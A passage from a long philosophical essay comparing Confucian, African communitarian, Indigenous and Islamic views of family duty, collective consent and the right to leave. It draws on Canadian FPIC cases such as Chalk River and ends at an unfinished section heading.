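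In Hirschman's terms, the minister has both voice (he can object) and exit (he can leave), while the son has only voice. A father who knows that his son will follow him anyway can ignore the son's weeping, so the duty to remonstrate will work best in families where the father is already willing to listen, which are the families that need it least.

The third substitute for choice is self-cultivation. The *Great Learning*, one of the central Confucian texts, makes it the root of everything else for everyone from the emperor to the common people. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Rosemont regards freedom as an achievement and thinks we begin to be free only "when we want to meet our responsibilities". In this sense, a son who visits his mother gladly is freer than one who visits to avoid feeling guilty.

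This describes something real, since people who enjoy what they have to do feel less inner conflict. But it would be a dangerous definition of political freedom. A government could claim to free its citizens by training them to want their duties, and the better the training worked, the fewer of them would complain.

### Laws on supporting parents

Bell (2005), in *A Communitarian Critique of Liberalism*, reports that hardly anyone in East Asia disputes that children should look after aged parents, and that political debate is mostly about the means. Mainland China, Japan and Singapore legally require children to support their parents financially, while South Korea and Hong Kong rely more on tax breaks and housing benefits that make it easier to care for parents at home.

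Singapore's Maintenance of Parents Act (1995) lets people aged sixty or over who cannot support themselves ask a tribunal to order their children to pay for their upkeep. The tribunal can reduce the amount or refuse the claim if the parent abandoned, abused or neglected the child, so the duty is partly reciprocal, as Confucians generally think it should be.

In 2013 China also began to require adult children who live apart from their parents to visit or contact them often. A court in the city of Wuxi promptly ordered a woman to visit her 77-year-old mother at least once every two months. Confucius would probably have thought this missed the point, because a court can order support or visits but not respect. He complains in the *Analects* that people call themselves filial for feeding their parents, though they feed their dogs and horses too.

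Bell also cites a 2001 American survey in which 42% of Asian-Americans said they helped to care for or support parents or other relatives, compared with fewer than one in five whites. Almost three-quarters of the Asian-Americans thought they should be doing more for their parents. The gap between the groups could partly reflect differences in how many respondents had parents who lived nearby or needed money. But no American law like Singapore's explains it, so the sense of duty seems able to persist after families move to another continent.

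Such laws do not conflict with a right to leave. A woman can legally move from Singapore to Canada, but she still owes her parents support. UniGov could adopt a similar rule, although it would need officials who could collect money from a daughter on one island for her parents on another. Unlike Alexander's tax on departing families, the rule would enforce a debt to two particular people, based on a relationship the daughter never chose.

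### Rights held in reserve

Chinese critics attacked Confucian family duties long before Western liberals took an interest in them. During the May Fourth movement, which began with student protests in 1919, many intellectuals blamed Confucianism for China's weakness and for suppressing the individual. The most forceful was Chen Duxiu, who later helped found the Chinese Communist Party (Chan, *Moral Autonomy, Civil Liberties, and Confucianism*, 2002).

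Joseph Chan, a political theorist from Hong Kong, accepts part of the charge. He argues in the same article that Confucians already value moral autonomy, since they want people to act well from their own conviction, and that this gives some support to toleration. But moral autonomy does not protect someone whose choices are merely her own, such as a woman who wants to be a dancer when her parents want her to be a doctor. Chan therefore wants Confucians to value personal autonomy too, which he sees as a revision from within the tradition.

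Chan is similarly cautious about rights. In an interview with the HKU Bulletin (2013), he described a mother who reads her daughter's mail to learn more about her life. If the daughter claims a right to privacy, she may be correct, but she has told her mother very little about why the letters matter to her or why she did not show them. Chan thinks that people in a good relationship rely on care, respect and shared customs, and that they should appeal to rights only when the relationship has broken down.

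Philosophers draw opposite conclusions from this idea of rights as a fallback. According to *作为“备用机制”的儒家权利* ("Confucian Rights as a 'Fallback Apparatus'"), Chan takes it to show that Confucianism is compatible with rights, while Ames and Craig Ihara take it to show how far Confucianism is from liberalism. Li (2017), in *Education as a Human Right*, agrees with Chan that societies should establish human rights on this basis.

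In *Are Individual Rights Necessary?*, Ihara compares people in a community to a basketball team, where each player has a role and talk of rights seems out of place. If the point guard never passes to the centre, he is playing badly, but it would be odd for her to say he had violated her rights. The comparison works because the players want the same thing and can quit the team. But if a coach hits a player, she needs more than a better understanding of her role.

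Rosemont and Ames have a better reason for keeping rights in the background. They observe that one can respect another person's right to speak without listening to her, so rights of this kind secure little unless people also care about one another. But this shows only that rights are not enough. Rosemont and Ames say that everyone has a moral obligation to respect others' civil and political rights, and they list independence, privacy and equality among the things people would partly give up by caring less about autonomy.

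Chan still lets the state promote a conception of the good. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Confucian Perfectionism*, a review of his later book, reports that he judges institutions by how well they promote material well-being, moral self-cultivation and virtuous relationships. He therefore openly gives up neutrality of justification, so dissenters at least know what they have to argue against.

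The Korean political theorist Sungmoon Kim wants citizens to have more say. In *Public Reason Confucianism* (2016), he argues that many Koreans share Confucian habits, such as respect for parents and elders, whether they are Christians, Buddhists or atheists. A state may therefore appeal to them in making law, provided citizens have equal rights and can challenge how it interprets these habits. Chan values democracy mainly for what it helps people achieve, whereas Kim thinks governing together is itself part of the good. Kim's version makes dissent easier, because a dissenter can dispute what filial piety requires without first showing that her family has failed.

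Other critics doubt that Confucius's followers thought of persons as nothing but roles. *Role Ethics and Criticism*, a post on a blog about Chinese philosophy, notes that Ames keeps appealing to standards such as growth, harmony and coherence when he describes roles lived well. Someone who judges her own role by these standards seems to have stepped back from it. Ames (2016), in *Theorizing "Person" in Confucian Ethics*, answers that the standards concern the quality of people's relationships and growth within the role itself, and are not independent of roles.

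This answer explains how a teacher can find that he teaches badly. It is less useful to a concubine or a slave, who needs a reason to reject the role rather than advice on how to grow within it. The early Confucians sometimes supplied such reasons. Xunzi, writing in the third century BCE, said that a son should follow what is right and not his father, and Confucius says in the *Analects* that an army can lose its commander but even a common man cannot be robbed of his will. Rosemont and Ames can fit these passages into role ethics, but the passages fit more easily with the view that a self can judge its roles.

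### Asian values

In the 1990s Lee Kuan Yew, who had been Singapore's prime minister for three decades, claimed that Asians preferred a society "with communitarian values" to American individualism. He meant a society that put its own interests before the individual's. Several Asian officials used similar claims to reject Western pressure over human rights and democracy. People abroad took notice largely because East Asian economies were growing fast, and were less impressed after the 1997 financial crisis.

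Hansen (1997), in *The Asian Values Debate and the Moral Synthesis Goals of Comparative Philosophy*, thinks the appeal to Asian values combined an excuse with a request for moral respect. The two fit together poorly, because people who ask to be excused concede that something needs excusing.

Kim Dae-jung, a Korean dissident once sentenced to death by a military court and later president, answered Lee in *Is Culture Destiny?* (1994). He pointed out that Lee's government praised the family but regulated private conduct, even chewing gum. He also found democratic ideas in Asian traditions, especially in the work of the Confucian philosopher Mencius. Mencius held that a ruler could lose heaven's mandate by governing badly, which Kim took to mean that the people could then overthrow the ruler. The Chinese article on fallback rights gives a less democratic reading, in which great nobles could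 depose a tyrant but ordinary people could not. Kim was probably wrong about the ancient texts, but later Confucians could still extend this power from nobles to everyone.

The economist Amartya Sen replied in *Human Rights and Asian Values* (1997) that Asia, with about 60% of the world's population, has no single set of values. The Indian emperor Ashoka promoted religious tolerance in the third century BCE, and Confucius advised a student who asked how to serve a prince to tell the truth even if it gave offence. Sen also found little evidence that authoritarian rule helps economies grow.

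These replies defeat Lee's argument as a defence of his government, but quotations from emperors and sages can't settle whether most people in Singapore ranked community above individual liberty. Bell moved there in 1991 expecting pure communitarianism and found something more complicated. He thinks critics were mostly right to dismiss the official case as self-serving, but that the less official Asian writers, who neither accepted nor rejected liberal democracy as a whole, deserved more attention.

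### Unequal roles

The roles in the early Confucian texts were unequal. Confucius complains in the *Analects* that women and petty men are hard to deal with, and later tradition taught that a woman should follow her father, then her husband and finally her son. A feminist can accept that people live in relationships and still object to these particular relationships. If a wife is nothing but her roles, and her main role is to obey, it is hard to see on what grounds she could object.

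Rosemont concedes that the classical texts give women a subordinate place. He finds this paradoxical, because the Confucian idea of a person resembles the one that the psychologist Carol Gilligan found among American women, who tended to define themselves by attachment while men defined themselves by separation. Chenyang Li later argued in *The Confucian Concept of Jen and the Feminist Ethics of Care* (1994) that *ren* has much in common with feminist ideas of care and that Confucians can give up their sexism and keep *ren*. Ranjoo Seodu Herr replied in *Is Confucianism Compatible with Care Ethics?* (2003) that the likeness is superficial. It is also doubtful that a resemblance to how women describe themselves supports the Confucian idea, since women may define themselves by attachment partly because others have left them to do the caring.

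Domestic violence is a harder test of role ethics, and *Confucian Role Ethics in the 21st Century* includes it in its title as an issue for anyone who wants to take role ethics seriously today. Rosemont and Ames agree that spousal abuse should be a crime, but they would have relatives, friends and neighbours try to deal with it first and call the police only as a last resort. They would also rather build communities in which abuse does not happen than perfect its punishment.

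Relatives sometimes stop a violent husband, but they may be his relatives, and a woman who has to exhaust every other remedy first is in danger while she does. The American experience with easier divorce suggests that the power to leave can protect a woman even if she never uses it. A Confucian who cares about marriages has good reason to want wives to have that power from the start.

Confucian roles can change, as they have in South Korea. Under the old family-head system, a woman joined her husband's family register when she married, and headship passed to a son ahead of his mother. Confucian associations defended the system as part of Korean tradition, but the Constitutional Court ruled it unconstitutional in 2005, and it ended in 2008. Korean sons and daughters still have duties to their parents. The change supports Sungmoon Kim's view that citizens can revise Confucian customs through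 democratic institutions, though the women who campaigned for it relied heavily on individual rights.

### Becoming a person

African philosophers have disagreed about whether someone can fail to be a person. The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti claimed that this is possible in *Person and Community in African Traditional Thought* (1984). He wrote that Western philosophers usually define a person by a feature the individual has on her own, such as reason or memory. He thought that in African societies the community defines the person, and he adopted the Kenyan scholar John Mbiti's phrase "I am because we are".

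Menkiti held that a newborn is human but not yet a person. She becomes one gradually, as the community takes her in through rites and she learns to carry out her obligations, and she can do badly at it. As evidence, he pointed to the many communities that bury a small child with little ceremony and an elder with a great deal, which he read as a sign that the elder had become more of a person. He also noted that English speakers readily call a baby "it". Because personhood depends on meeting obligations, he gave duties to the community priority over individual rights.

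The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye thought this went too far. In *Tradition and Modernity* (1997), he defended what he called moderate communitarianism, drawing mostly on the language and proverbs of the Akan people of Ghana. An Akan speaker who says of a cruel man that "he is not a person" is judging his conduct, not giving others permission to treat him as a thing. According to another Akan saying, all persons are children of God. Gyekye also doubted the evidence from funerals, since an elaborate burial may reflect a man's standing, and many old people are wicked.

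Gyekye agreed that nobody becomes who she is alone, but he held that community only partly constitutes a person. In his view, people also have reason, a moral sense and a capacity for choice, so they can question their community's values and try to change them. He compared a clan to a cluster of trees that look joined from far away but stand separately up close.

Menkiti and Gyekye were partly talking about different things. Menkiti described an achievement, as Confucians do when they speak of *ren*, while Gyekye described what every human being has from the start. A community can honour people for achieving personhood without denying anyone basic protection. The disagreement becomes serious when the community must decide how to treat those who fail to achieve it. Menkiti says little to rule out treating them badly, whereas Gyekye holds that they keep their dignity and rights.

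Bernard Matolino, in *Radicals versus Moderates* (2009), argued that Gyekye was less moderate than he claimed. Gyekye accepted individual rights but denied that they generally outrank duties, and he expected people to give up some of their claims for the common good. The criticism has some force, because Gyekye gives individuals a voice in the community's decisions but is not very clear about when they may refuse them.

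Thaddeus Metz, an American-born philosopher who works in South Africa, derived rights from relationships themselves. He started from *ubuntu*, a word for humanness in several southern African languages, and from the saying that a person is a person through other persons. In *Ubuntu as a Moral Theory and Human Rights in South Africa* (2011), he argued that human beings have dignity because they are capable of communal relationships, which have two parts:

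- People identify with one another. They think of themselves as "we" and cooperate on shared projects.
- They show solidarity. They help one another, and they do it out of sympathy and for the other person's sake.

Metz's theory protects the capacity for relationships such as friendship or a loving family, so people keep their dignity even when they have no community or have quarrelled with the one they had. On his account, slavery and torture violate human rights because they are extremely unfriendly ways to treat someone capable of friendship. Force can still be justified against someone who is being unfriendly, such as a kidnapper, if it is needed to stop him.

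The account has trouble with people who cannot take part in such relationships, perhaps because of severe brain damage. In *A Relational Moral Theory* (2022), Metz answers that they still have some moral status because others can identify with them and care for them, but less than people who can also return the care. Many people would find this lower status hard to accept. Gyekye could point to the Akan saying about God's children, which has no such exception.

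### What each account protects when someone leaves

These philosophers would each respond differently to the woman on Alexander's island whose father is going blind. Confucius says in the *Analects* that people should not travel far while their parents are alive, or should have a definite destination if they do. Rosemont and Ames could therefore accept her leaving, but they would want her to remain a daughter while she was away, perhaps by writing, sending money and coming back when her mother fell ill. They would give her relationships priority over her freedom to leave, and if her parents refused to discuss it, she would find little else in role ethics to appeal to.

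Menkiti could say that she is leaving the people among whom she has been becoming a person and will have to begin again elsewhere. A new community might take her in. He does not say that the old one may hold her by force, but elders who thought her duties unfinished could easily use his ranking of duties over rights to argue that it may. Gyekye would give her a right to set against their claim, and she could tell them that the custom of leaving the care of parents to daughters is unfair. He would still expect her to count her father's needs as a claim on her.

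Metz gives the best reason for not keeping her there by force. He thinks cooperation in a communal relationship has to be voluntary, so parents who locked her in would destroy the relationship they were trying to keep. She has obligations under the same theory, because leaving a blind man without care would be a failure of solidarity. Metz can object to both acts on the same ground, without assuming that she is a chooser with no ties.

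Chan would have the family talk first and would let her claim a right to leave if talking failed. If her parents or the island's elders decide whether it has failed, she may wait for years, and in a violent home she may not be safe while she waits. So she has to be able to decide for herself, without proving anything to an official. That gives her the same free ticket that UniGov offers, though Chan would hope she spoke to her parents and brother before asking for it.

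## Consent given by a people: Indigenous self-determination

Indigenous peoples claim a right to decide together on matters such as whether nuclear waste is stored on their land, under a standard called free, prior and informed consent (FPIC). UniGov's free ticket would do little to help a people keep the waste out. Every member could use one to move somewhere pleasant, but nobody would then be left to object, and construction could begin.

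Alexander does not need this standard, because his colonists sail to islands where nobody seems to live. Europeans who founded new societies in the Americas, Australia and New Zealand mostly settled where other people already lived. Anyone designing one framework for the whole world is in a similar position. Asking each inhabitant which community he would like to join will not show whether his people ever agreed to the framework.

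### What the standard requires

The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in 2007 by 144 votes to 4. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it, though all four have since endorsed it. Under Article 3, Indigenous peoples have a right to self-determination, which covers their political status and their economic, social and cultural development. Other articles apply this right to particular decisions:

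- Article 10 forbids states to relocate a people without its free, prior and informed consent.
- Articles 19 and 32 require states to consult a people in order to obtain its consent before they adopt measures that may affect it or approve projects that affect its land.
- Article 29 requires states to take effective measures to keep hazardous materials off a people's land unless it consents.
- Article 28 gives a people a right to redress for land that others took without its consent, by return of the land where possible.

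A 2005 UN workshop defined free, prior and informed consent. Consent is free if nobody obtains it by threats or manipulation. It is prior if officials ask before they authorise anything and give the people concerned time to decide in their own way. It is informed if they know where a project will go, how large it will be, what it is likely to do and whether it can be undone. The Cheam First Nation in British Columbia has gone to court partly over whether consent was informed. *Cheam First Nation Launches Judicial Review Against the “National Interest” Listing* (Fraser Valley News Network, 2026) reports that the nation's chief objects that the Canadian government declared a pipeline in the national interest without a study or a precise route. The court has not yet ruled.

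Under free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), a people consents through its own representative institutions, whereas a surgeon needs consent only from the individual patient. A company therefore cannot bypass a people's refusal by finding members who will sign, and one member's objection does not necessarily stop what the others have accepted.

The International Labour Organization's Convention 169 (1989) is older than the Declaration. It is legally binding, but only on the two dozen or so states that have ratified it, which do not include Canada or the United States. Governments must consult Indigenous peoples with the aim of reaching "agreement or consent". Relocation normally requires a people's consent, but if they refuse, a government may still move them after following procedures in national law, such as a public inquiry.

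### Land that members cannot take with them

Vine Deloria Jr., a Standing Rock Sioux scholar, argued in *God Is Red* (1973) that Western thinkers organise the world mainly by time and American Indians mainly by place. A Christian can tell the story of the crucifixion in any country, but many tribal ceremonies belong to a particular mountain or lake, where people have duties they cannot carry out anywhere else. If the place is destroyed, the religion may end even if every believer survives and remains free to believe.

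The US Supreme Court came close to accepting this description in *Lyng v. Northwest Indian Cemetery Protective Association* (1988) and still ruled against the tribes. The Forest Service wanted to build a road through high country in California that the Yurok, Karuk and Tolowa peoples held sacred. The Court assumed that the road might virtually destroy their ability to practise their religion. But it held that the Constitution did not protect the tribes, because the government was not forcing any individual to act against her beliefs. An official who checked only each believer's freedom would have found nothing wrong. Congress later protected the area, and the road was never finished.

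Kyle Whyte, a philosopher and citizen of the Potawatomi Nation, gives change a larger role than Deloria does. In *Settler Colonialism, Ecology, and Environmental Injustice* (2018), he describes "collective continuance", a society's capacity to decide for itself how to adapt to change while avoiding harms it could reasonably prevent. His examples include Anishinaabe peoples of the Great Lakes, who changed the size of their groups as they moved with the seasons. To do this, they needed dependable relationships with one another, with plants and animals, and with neighbouring peoples.

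According to Whyte, a people can survive the loss of its land. The US government forced many Potawatomi from the Great Lakes to Kansas, and some later moved to what is now Oklahoma, where the Citizen Potawatomi Nation governs today. Removal still harmed the Potawatomi, because they had to rebuild relationships they had not chosen to break.

Either account explains why paying each member may not be enough. Members alive today can accept money for a burial ground, but they are also giving up something their descendants would have inherited. A liberal may fairly ask how people who do not yet exist can have a claim on it. The same question applies to protecting the climate for future generations, and it is no easier to answer there.

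### What happened when tribal land was divided

The United States tried to replace collective land ownership with individual ownership under the Dawes Act of 1887. Senator Henry Dawes had visited the Cherokee and reported that every family had a home and the nation had no debt. But he thought they could not progress further while they held land in common, because they had "no selfishness, which is at the bottom of civilization".

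The Act let officials divide a reservation into plots. The head of a family generally received 160 acres, a single adult 80 and a child 40. The government held each plot in trust, normally for 25 years, after which the owner could sell it and had to pay tax on it. Any land left over counted as surplus, and the government could buy it and open it to settlers.

According to Judith Royster's *The Legacy of Allotment* (1995), Indian landholdings fell 65%, from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended allotment. Tribes lost roughly 60 million acres as surplus land or in other cessions to the government. Individuals later lost about 27 million more, some two-thirds of the land allotted to them.

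Most of the loss did not come from individual sales, so these figures do not show that free individual choice dissolved the tribes' territory. Many owners lost their plots because they could not pay the tax, and officials ended the trust early for people who had not asked them to. Nozick would condemn most of this as theft or fraud.

Even so, allotment shows why individual title is dangerous to a people. The owner of a plot could sell it to a rancher without asking anyone, and she might have good reasons, such as a sick child or a bad harvest. Her neighbours then had a fence across their grazing land and one fewer vote against the next proposed road. The tribe could not easily buy the plot back, so the losses accumulated.

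Plots that nobody sold also caused trouble, because they passed to more and more heirs. In *Hodel v. Irving* (1987), the US Supreme Court described a 40-acre tract in South Dakota that had 439 owners. It earned $1,080 a year in rent, of which one heir was entitled to a cent every 177 years, and the government spent an estimated $17,560 a year administering it.

A choice-based future could avoid all of this by letting a people own its land in common and forbid sales to outsiders, as Nozick's framework permits. But this becomes difficult when members leave. A colony can pay them in money for a share of what they built, but if it had to give each of them a piece of land, it would be breaking up the common land as allotment did.

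### Consulting, seeking consent and accepting a refusal

Governments and companies often use the word "consent" for three different arrangements. Suppose a government wants a copper mine on a people's land. Under a duty to consult, the government must explain the plan and listen to objections, but it may then approve the mine. Under a duty to seek consent, it must negotiate in good faith towards an agreement, but it may sometimes go ahead if the talks fail. If the people has a power to refuse, it can stop the mine.

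In *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled on logging and mining concessions that Suriname had granted in Saramaka territory without asking the Saramaka, who descend from Africans who escaped slavery and settled in the rainforest. As Canada's Federal Court later summarised the judgment, a state must consult the Saramaka early and according to their own traditions, and must also obtain their consent for large projects with a major impact. Suriname had argued that it was unclear who could act for the Saramaka. The Inter-American Court answered that the Saramaka should decide this themselves.

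In *Sarayaku v. Ecuador* (2012), the same court described how a company sought consent from individual members of an Indigenous people. Ecuador had given an oil consortium rights over much of the territory of the Kichwa people of Sarayaku, about 1,200 people in the Amazon. Their assembly turned down an offer of money in 2000. The company then approached members directly, offering medical care in return for signatures of support, paying some residents to recruit others, and giving personal gifts. It later left more than a tonne of explosives in the forest for seismic surveys. The court held that Ecuador itself had a duty to consult the people and could not leave this to a company.

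A signature can be weak evidence of consent even if nobody offers bribes. Suppose a mine would do a people 100 units of harm, and the company offers benefits worth 30 if they agree. If the people's leaders could stop the mine by refusing, they would, because accepting would leave the people 70 units worse off. But if there is a probability *p* that the government will approve the mine anyway, without the benefits, refusing has an expected loss of 100*p* units. The leaders will then sign if *p* is above 0.7, because refusing has the larger expected loss.

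Some Indigenous peoples welcome a mine, but a people that does not welcome it may sign the same document. An official who wants to know whether consent is free therefore has to ask what would have happened if the people had refused.

### The Chalk River case

Canadian judges have recently disagreed about how much the UN standard adds to consultation. Chalk River Laboratories, a nuclear research site, stands near the Ottawa River on land the government took in the 1940s without consulting the Algonquin people. Its operator, Canadian Nuclear Laboratories, wants to build a permanent disposal facility there for low-level radioactive waste. The national nuclear regulator approved the plan in January 2024, although Kebaowek First Nation, one of several Algonquin communities, had objected.

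Kebaowek First Nation complained about the process as well as the plan. It had asked for hearings in the community and for more than ten minutes to speak. The state company Atomic Energy of Canada told the regulator that free, prior and informed consent was the foundation of its work, but also that it would not seek or obtain consent.

In 2021, Canada's Parliament passed a law to bring federal law into line with the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. In 2025, the Federal Court held that the regulator should therefore have taken the Declaration into account. The judge called free, prior and informed consent "a right to a robust process" and said it was not a veto and did not guarantee any outcome. She ordered more consultation, adapted to Kebaowek First Nation's own laws and practices and aimed at agreement.

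The Federal Court of Appeal unanimously overturned this ruling on 16 October 2026. According to McMillan's *Federal Court Of Appeal Rules Federal UNDRIP Law Does Not Incorporate UNDRIP* (2026), an analysis by a Canadian law firm, the judges read the 2021 law as a framework for putting the Declaration into effect later. They also held that changing the laws is the job of the "Government of Canada", which does not include the regulator. In their view, the regulator owed Kebaowek only modest consultation, because Kebaowek's claim to own land does not cover the site and the facility would add no harm beyond the original taking.

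In *UNDRIP's Promise Deferred* (2026), the law firm JFK Law objects to this last step because the judges used an earlier dispossession as a reason to require less consultation now. The objection is a good one. By the judges' reasoning, a government that had taken the land and left it usable would have owed the Algonquin people more consultation than one that fenced it off for eighty years. The judges could answer that redress for the taking belongs in a different claim. The waste is also already at the site, much of it stored below modern standards, so a refusal would not give the Algonquin people clean land. But they could still have reason to want a say in how long the land stays contaminated and who watches over it.

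The dispute continues. In November First Peoples Law (2026) listed a report that Kebaowek had turned to the Supreme Court of Canada. That court is also due to hear a related case from British Columbia, where the Gitxaała Nation challenged a system that let people register mineral claims automatically, before anyone consulted the peoples whose land it was. The province's appeal court sided with the Gitxaała in December 2025. Western Standard's *Federal appeal court singles out clause Eby wrote as the BC difference* explains that British Columbia, unlike the federal government, has told judges to read every provincial law as consistent with the Declaration. According to Torys' *Kebaowek* (2026), the Supreme Court is expected to hear the case in 2027.

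Canadian law comes closest to recognizing a power to refuse when a people has proved that it owns its land collectively. Even then, a government can override a refusal if it shows a compelling purpose and keeps the harm in proportion. Ordinary landowners have a similar protection with similar limits, since a state can take a house to build a railway, though critics who reject any Indigenous "veto" sometimes forget this. Article 46 of the Declaration also allows limits, but only those strictly necessary to respect other people's rights and meet the most compelling needs of a democratic society.

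### Recognition and refusal

Glen Coulthard, a Yellowknives Dene political theorist, doubts that peoples should expect much from such courts. His *Red Skin, White Masks* (2014) partly answers Charles Taylor, who argued that failing to recognise people's identity harms them, and that states should therefore recognise distinct peoples. Coulthard draws on the anticolonial writer Frantz Fanon to reply that a colonial state recognises peoples on terms that leave its own power over land in place. Those who seek its recognition may come to accept these terms as their own.

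The Nuchatlaht, a small people on Canada's west coast, show what he means. To win title to part of Nootka Island, they have to prove that they exclusively occupied it when Britain asserted sovereignty in 1846, though nobody has asked Canada to prove its own title in the same way. As evidence, they pointed to more than 8,000 trees from which their people had taken bark or wood. Ha-Shilth-Sa's *Nuchatlaht title case heads to Supreme Court of Canada* (2026) reports that a trial judge gave them less than 12 square kilometres, while an appeal court gave them all 201. The Supreme Court will now decide the case.

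The appeal ruling also counts against Coulthard, since 201 square kilometres would be worth having. He wants people to be wary of going to court, though he does not rule it out, and to put more effort into rebuilding their own economies and governments. He thinks people learn from the land how to live with one another and with other creatures, through practices such as hunting and sharing what they catch, and he calls this "grounded normativity". It resembles MacIntyre's account of practices, but the practices Coulthard describes depend on a particular place, unlike MacIntyre's example of chess.

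Audra Simpson, an anthropologist from the Mohawk community of Kahnawà:ke, near Montreal, starts from people who decline to seek recognition from the state, which she calls "refusal" in *Mohawk Interruptus* (2014). The Mohawks belong to the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, Confederacy, which issues its own passports. In 2010 Britain would not admit the confederacy's team on these passports for the world championship in lacrosse, a sport their ancestors invented. The players could have travelled as Canadians or Americans, but they chose to miss the tournament instead.

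Refusal in Simpson's sense rejects the state's authority to put the question, which a people accepts when it answers "no" in a consultation. The lacrosse players, for example, disputed the state's authority to say who they were. A framework that offers every individual the same passport and free ticket can record that objection only as a preference for staying at home.

Coulthard mainly warns about what state recognition does to those who seek it, while Simpson describes people who act as though their sovereignty never ended. Deloria was more willing to work through American institutions and spent years arguing for treaty rights. None of them would be satisfied with an island of their own if UniGov kept final authority over every island.

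### A river with legal standing

The Māori peoples of the Whanganui River in New Zealand negotiated with the state and got their relationship with the river written into law. They regard the river as an ancestor and have a saying, "I am the River and the River is me". After well over a century of petitions and lawsuits, Parliament passed the Te Awa Tupua Act in 2017. It recognises the river as an indivisible living whole from the mountains to the sea and makes it a legal person.

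Two people act for the river, one nominated by the Māori groups with interests in it and the other by the government. Under the Act, the river now owns the riverbed that previously belonged to the government. The government also paid NZ$80 million in redress and put NZ$30 million into a fund for the river's health.

The two guardians must act for the river's health and wellbeing, and local residents cannot sell it by majority vote. But the Act leaves private land and existing permits unchanged, including permits that let a power company divert water near the source. Officials must recognise the river's status when making decisions under many other laws, though the guardians have no general power to forbid a project.

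Coulthard's worry applies here as well, because the state chooses one of the two people who speak for the river. Legal personhood is also a borrowed idea, used more often for companies than for a river regarded as an ancestor. Still, the Whanganui peoples wanted the law, and it protects a collective relationship with the river that would disappear if each family held a share in the water.

### Who speaks for a people

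The Chalk River case shows how hard it can be to establish when a people has consented. The regulator's staff thought an Algonquin tribal council would coordinate consultation with its member communities, but in 2021 the council complained that the staff were using it to avoid dealing with those communities. The Algonquins of Pikwàkanagàn First Nation consented to the facility, and the Federal Court described Kebaowek as "but one voice" among the Algonquin people who hold the rights.

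Governments can take advantage of such divisions by choosing the most agreeable partner. In a dispute over a mine, the Tsetsaut Skii km Lax Ha Nation (2026), a small people in British Columbia, argued that the province could not make up for neglecting it by pointing to agreements with other First Nations. In June 2026 a judge overturned a decision that had favoured the mine, ruling that the province had not consulted the nation properly.

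Sometimes the disagreement is between neighbours who would be affected differently. *Attawapiskat group taking feds to court over Ring of Fire road* (Yadav, 2026) describes a grassroots group suing to stop a road into a mining region of northern Ontario. Webequie First Nation proposed the road, which would link the community to the region. The group's founder calls its members "protectors" of the land. They may be right that the road would damage it, but they are not an elected council, and the people of Webequie have their own reasons for wanting a road.

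A dissenter within a people has even less legal protection. In *Behn v. Moulton Contracting* (2013), members of a family in British Columbia had blocked a logging company's access to their traditional trapping area. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the government owed the duty to consult to their First Nation and not to them as individuals, though the First Nation could have authorised them to act for it. This prevents a company from winning over members one at a time, but it also means that a family whose leaders ignore its objections may be unable to stop the logging.

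Collective rights can place the heaviest burden on members whose belonging is disputed. In 1981 Kahnawà:ke adopted a rule that Mohawks who married non-Indigenous people from then on could not live there. Residents feared losing what little land they had, and Canadian law had already damaged the community by stripping women of Indian status if they married outsiders. But the rule made people choose between a partner and their home, and a Quebec court found it discriminatory in 2018. A community could protect its land with less harm by letting such couples stay but preventing outsiders from owning or inheriting land.

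Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) does not require a people to stop its members from leaving. Someone can leave a reserve without weakening her people's right to stay there or to refuse a mine. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples also guarantees its rights equally to women and men. The conflict between individual choice and collective self-determination is sharper for members who want to stay but live differently, because a right to leave only lets them choose between obeying and going.

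Whyte suggests in *Too Late for Indigenous Climate Justice* (2020) that consent depends on relationships of trust and accountability, which take a long time to build. Where governments have broken those relationships, a hurried project may be unable to obtain genuine consent, however careful its forms are. This makes FPIC demanding, but it matches what people expect in other settings such as medicine, where a longer consent form would not reassure a patient who had good reason to distrust her surgeon.

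### Recordings of a language

In a 2020 position paper, the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group applied a similar idea to data. It recommended that Indigenous communities control how others collect, analyse and use their data, and decide when to share it. The group expected each community to develop its own approach, and asked designers to begin with the protocols of the place where they are working.

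Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in northern New Zealand, had already faced such a decision. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to record themselves reading aloud, and within ten days it had more than 300 hours of speech for training speech-recognition software. An American company also offered to pay speakers by the hour for recordings. Te Hiku refused to sell and urged others to refuse too. It feared that outsiders would use the recordings to build products to sell back to Māori, whom earlier governments had punished for speaking the language at school.

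No single speaker gives up much by selling an hour of her voice, just as no single plot sold after 1887 ended a reservation. But a speaker's voice is more intimately hers than a plot of land is. Te Hiku can reasonably refuse to release an archive that people entrusted to it, but it would need a much better reason to forbid a woman to record herself. It has only tried to persuade speakers not to.

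## Islamic thought on autonomy and the common good

Te Hiku left the final decision to each speaker. Defenders of a choice-based future would approve, because they tend to think a rule binds someone only if it has some basis in her own will. On a strict version, she must have agreed to the rule. Most philosophers prefer a weaker version, on which she could accept it if she reasoned well. Immanuel Kant thought moral laws bind people because their own reason lays those laws down, and Rawls asks what people would accept behind a veil of ignorance.

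Most Muslim theologians have held that a duty exists because God commanded it, and that someone who rejects the command still has the duty. The Persian theologian and jurist Abu Hamid al-Ghazali (d. 1111) defined a legal ruling as God's address to responsible people about their actions. He belonged to the Ash'arite school, which held that no act is obligatory until God commands it. The rival Mu'tazilites thought reason could recognise some wrongs, such as injustice, without revelation, but neither school thought that a wrong depended on anyone's agreement.

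A believer has to conclude that a command really comes from God, and al-Ghazali expected her to use reason to do so. But the duty to obey exists whether or not she reaches that conclusion.

In this view, human freedom matters as the ability to do what God requires. Only sane adults have legal duties, the Qur'an says God burdens no soul beyond its capacity, and someone who renounces Islam at swordpoint has not sinned. The Andalusian jurist Abu Ishaq al-Shatibi (d. 1388) wrote that the law is meant to free people from their desires, so that they serve God by choice as they already do by necessity. When Alexander eats the donuts in the doctors' lounge against his better judgment, al-Shatibi would say he is not free. Many liberals would agree, but would add that he is bound by his diet because he adopted it.

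### How jurists decide what is good for people

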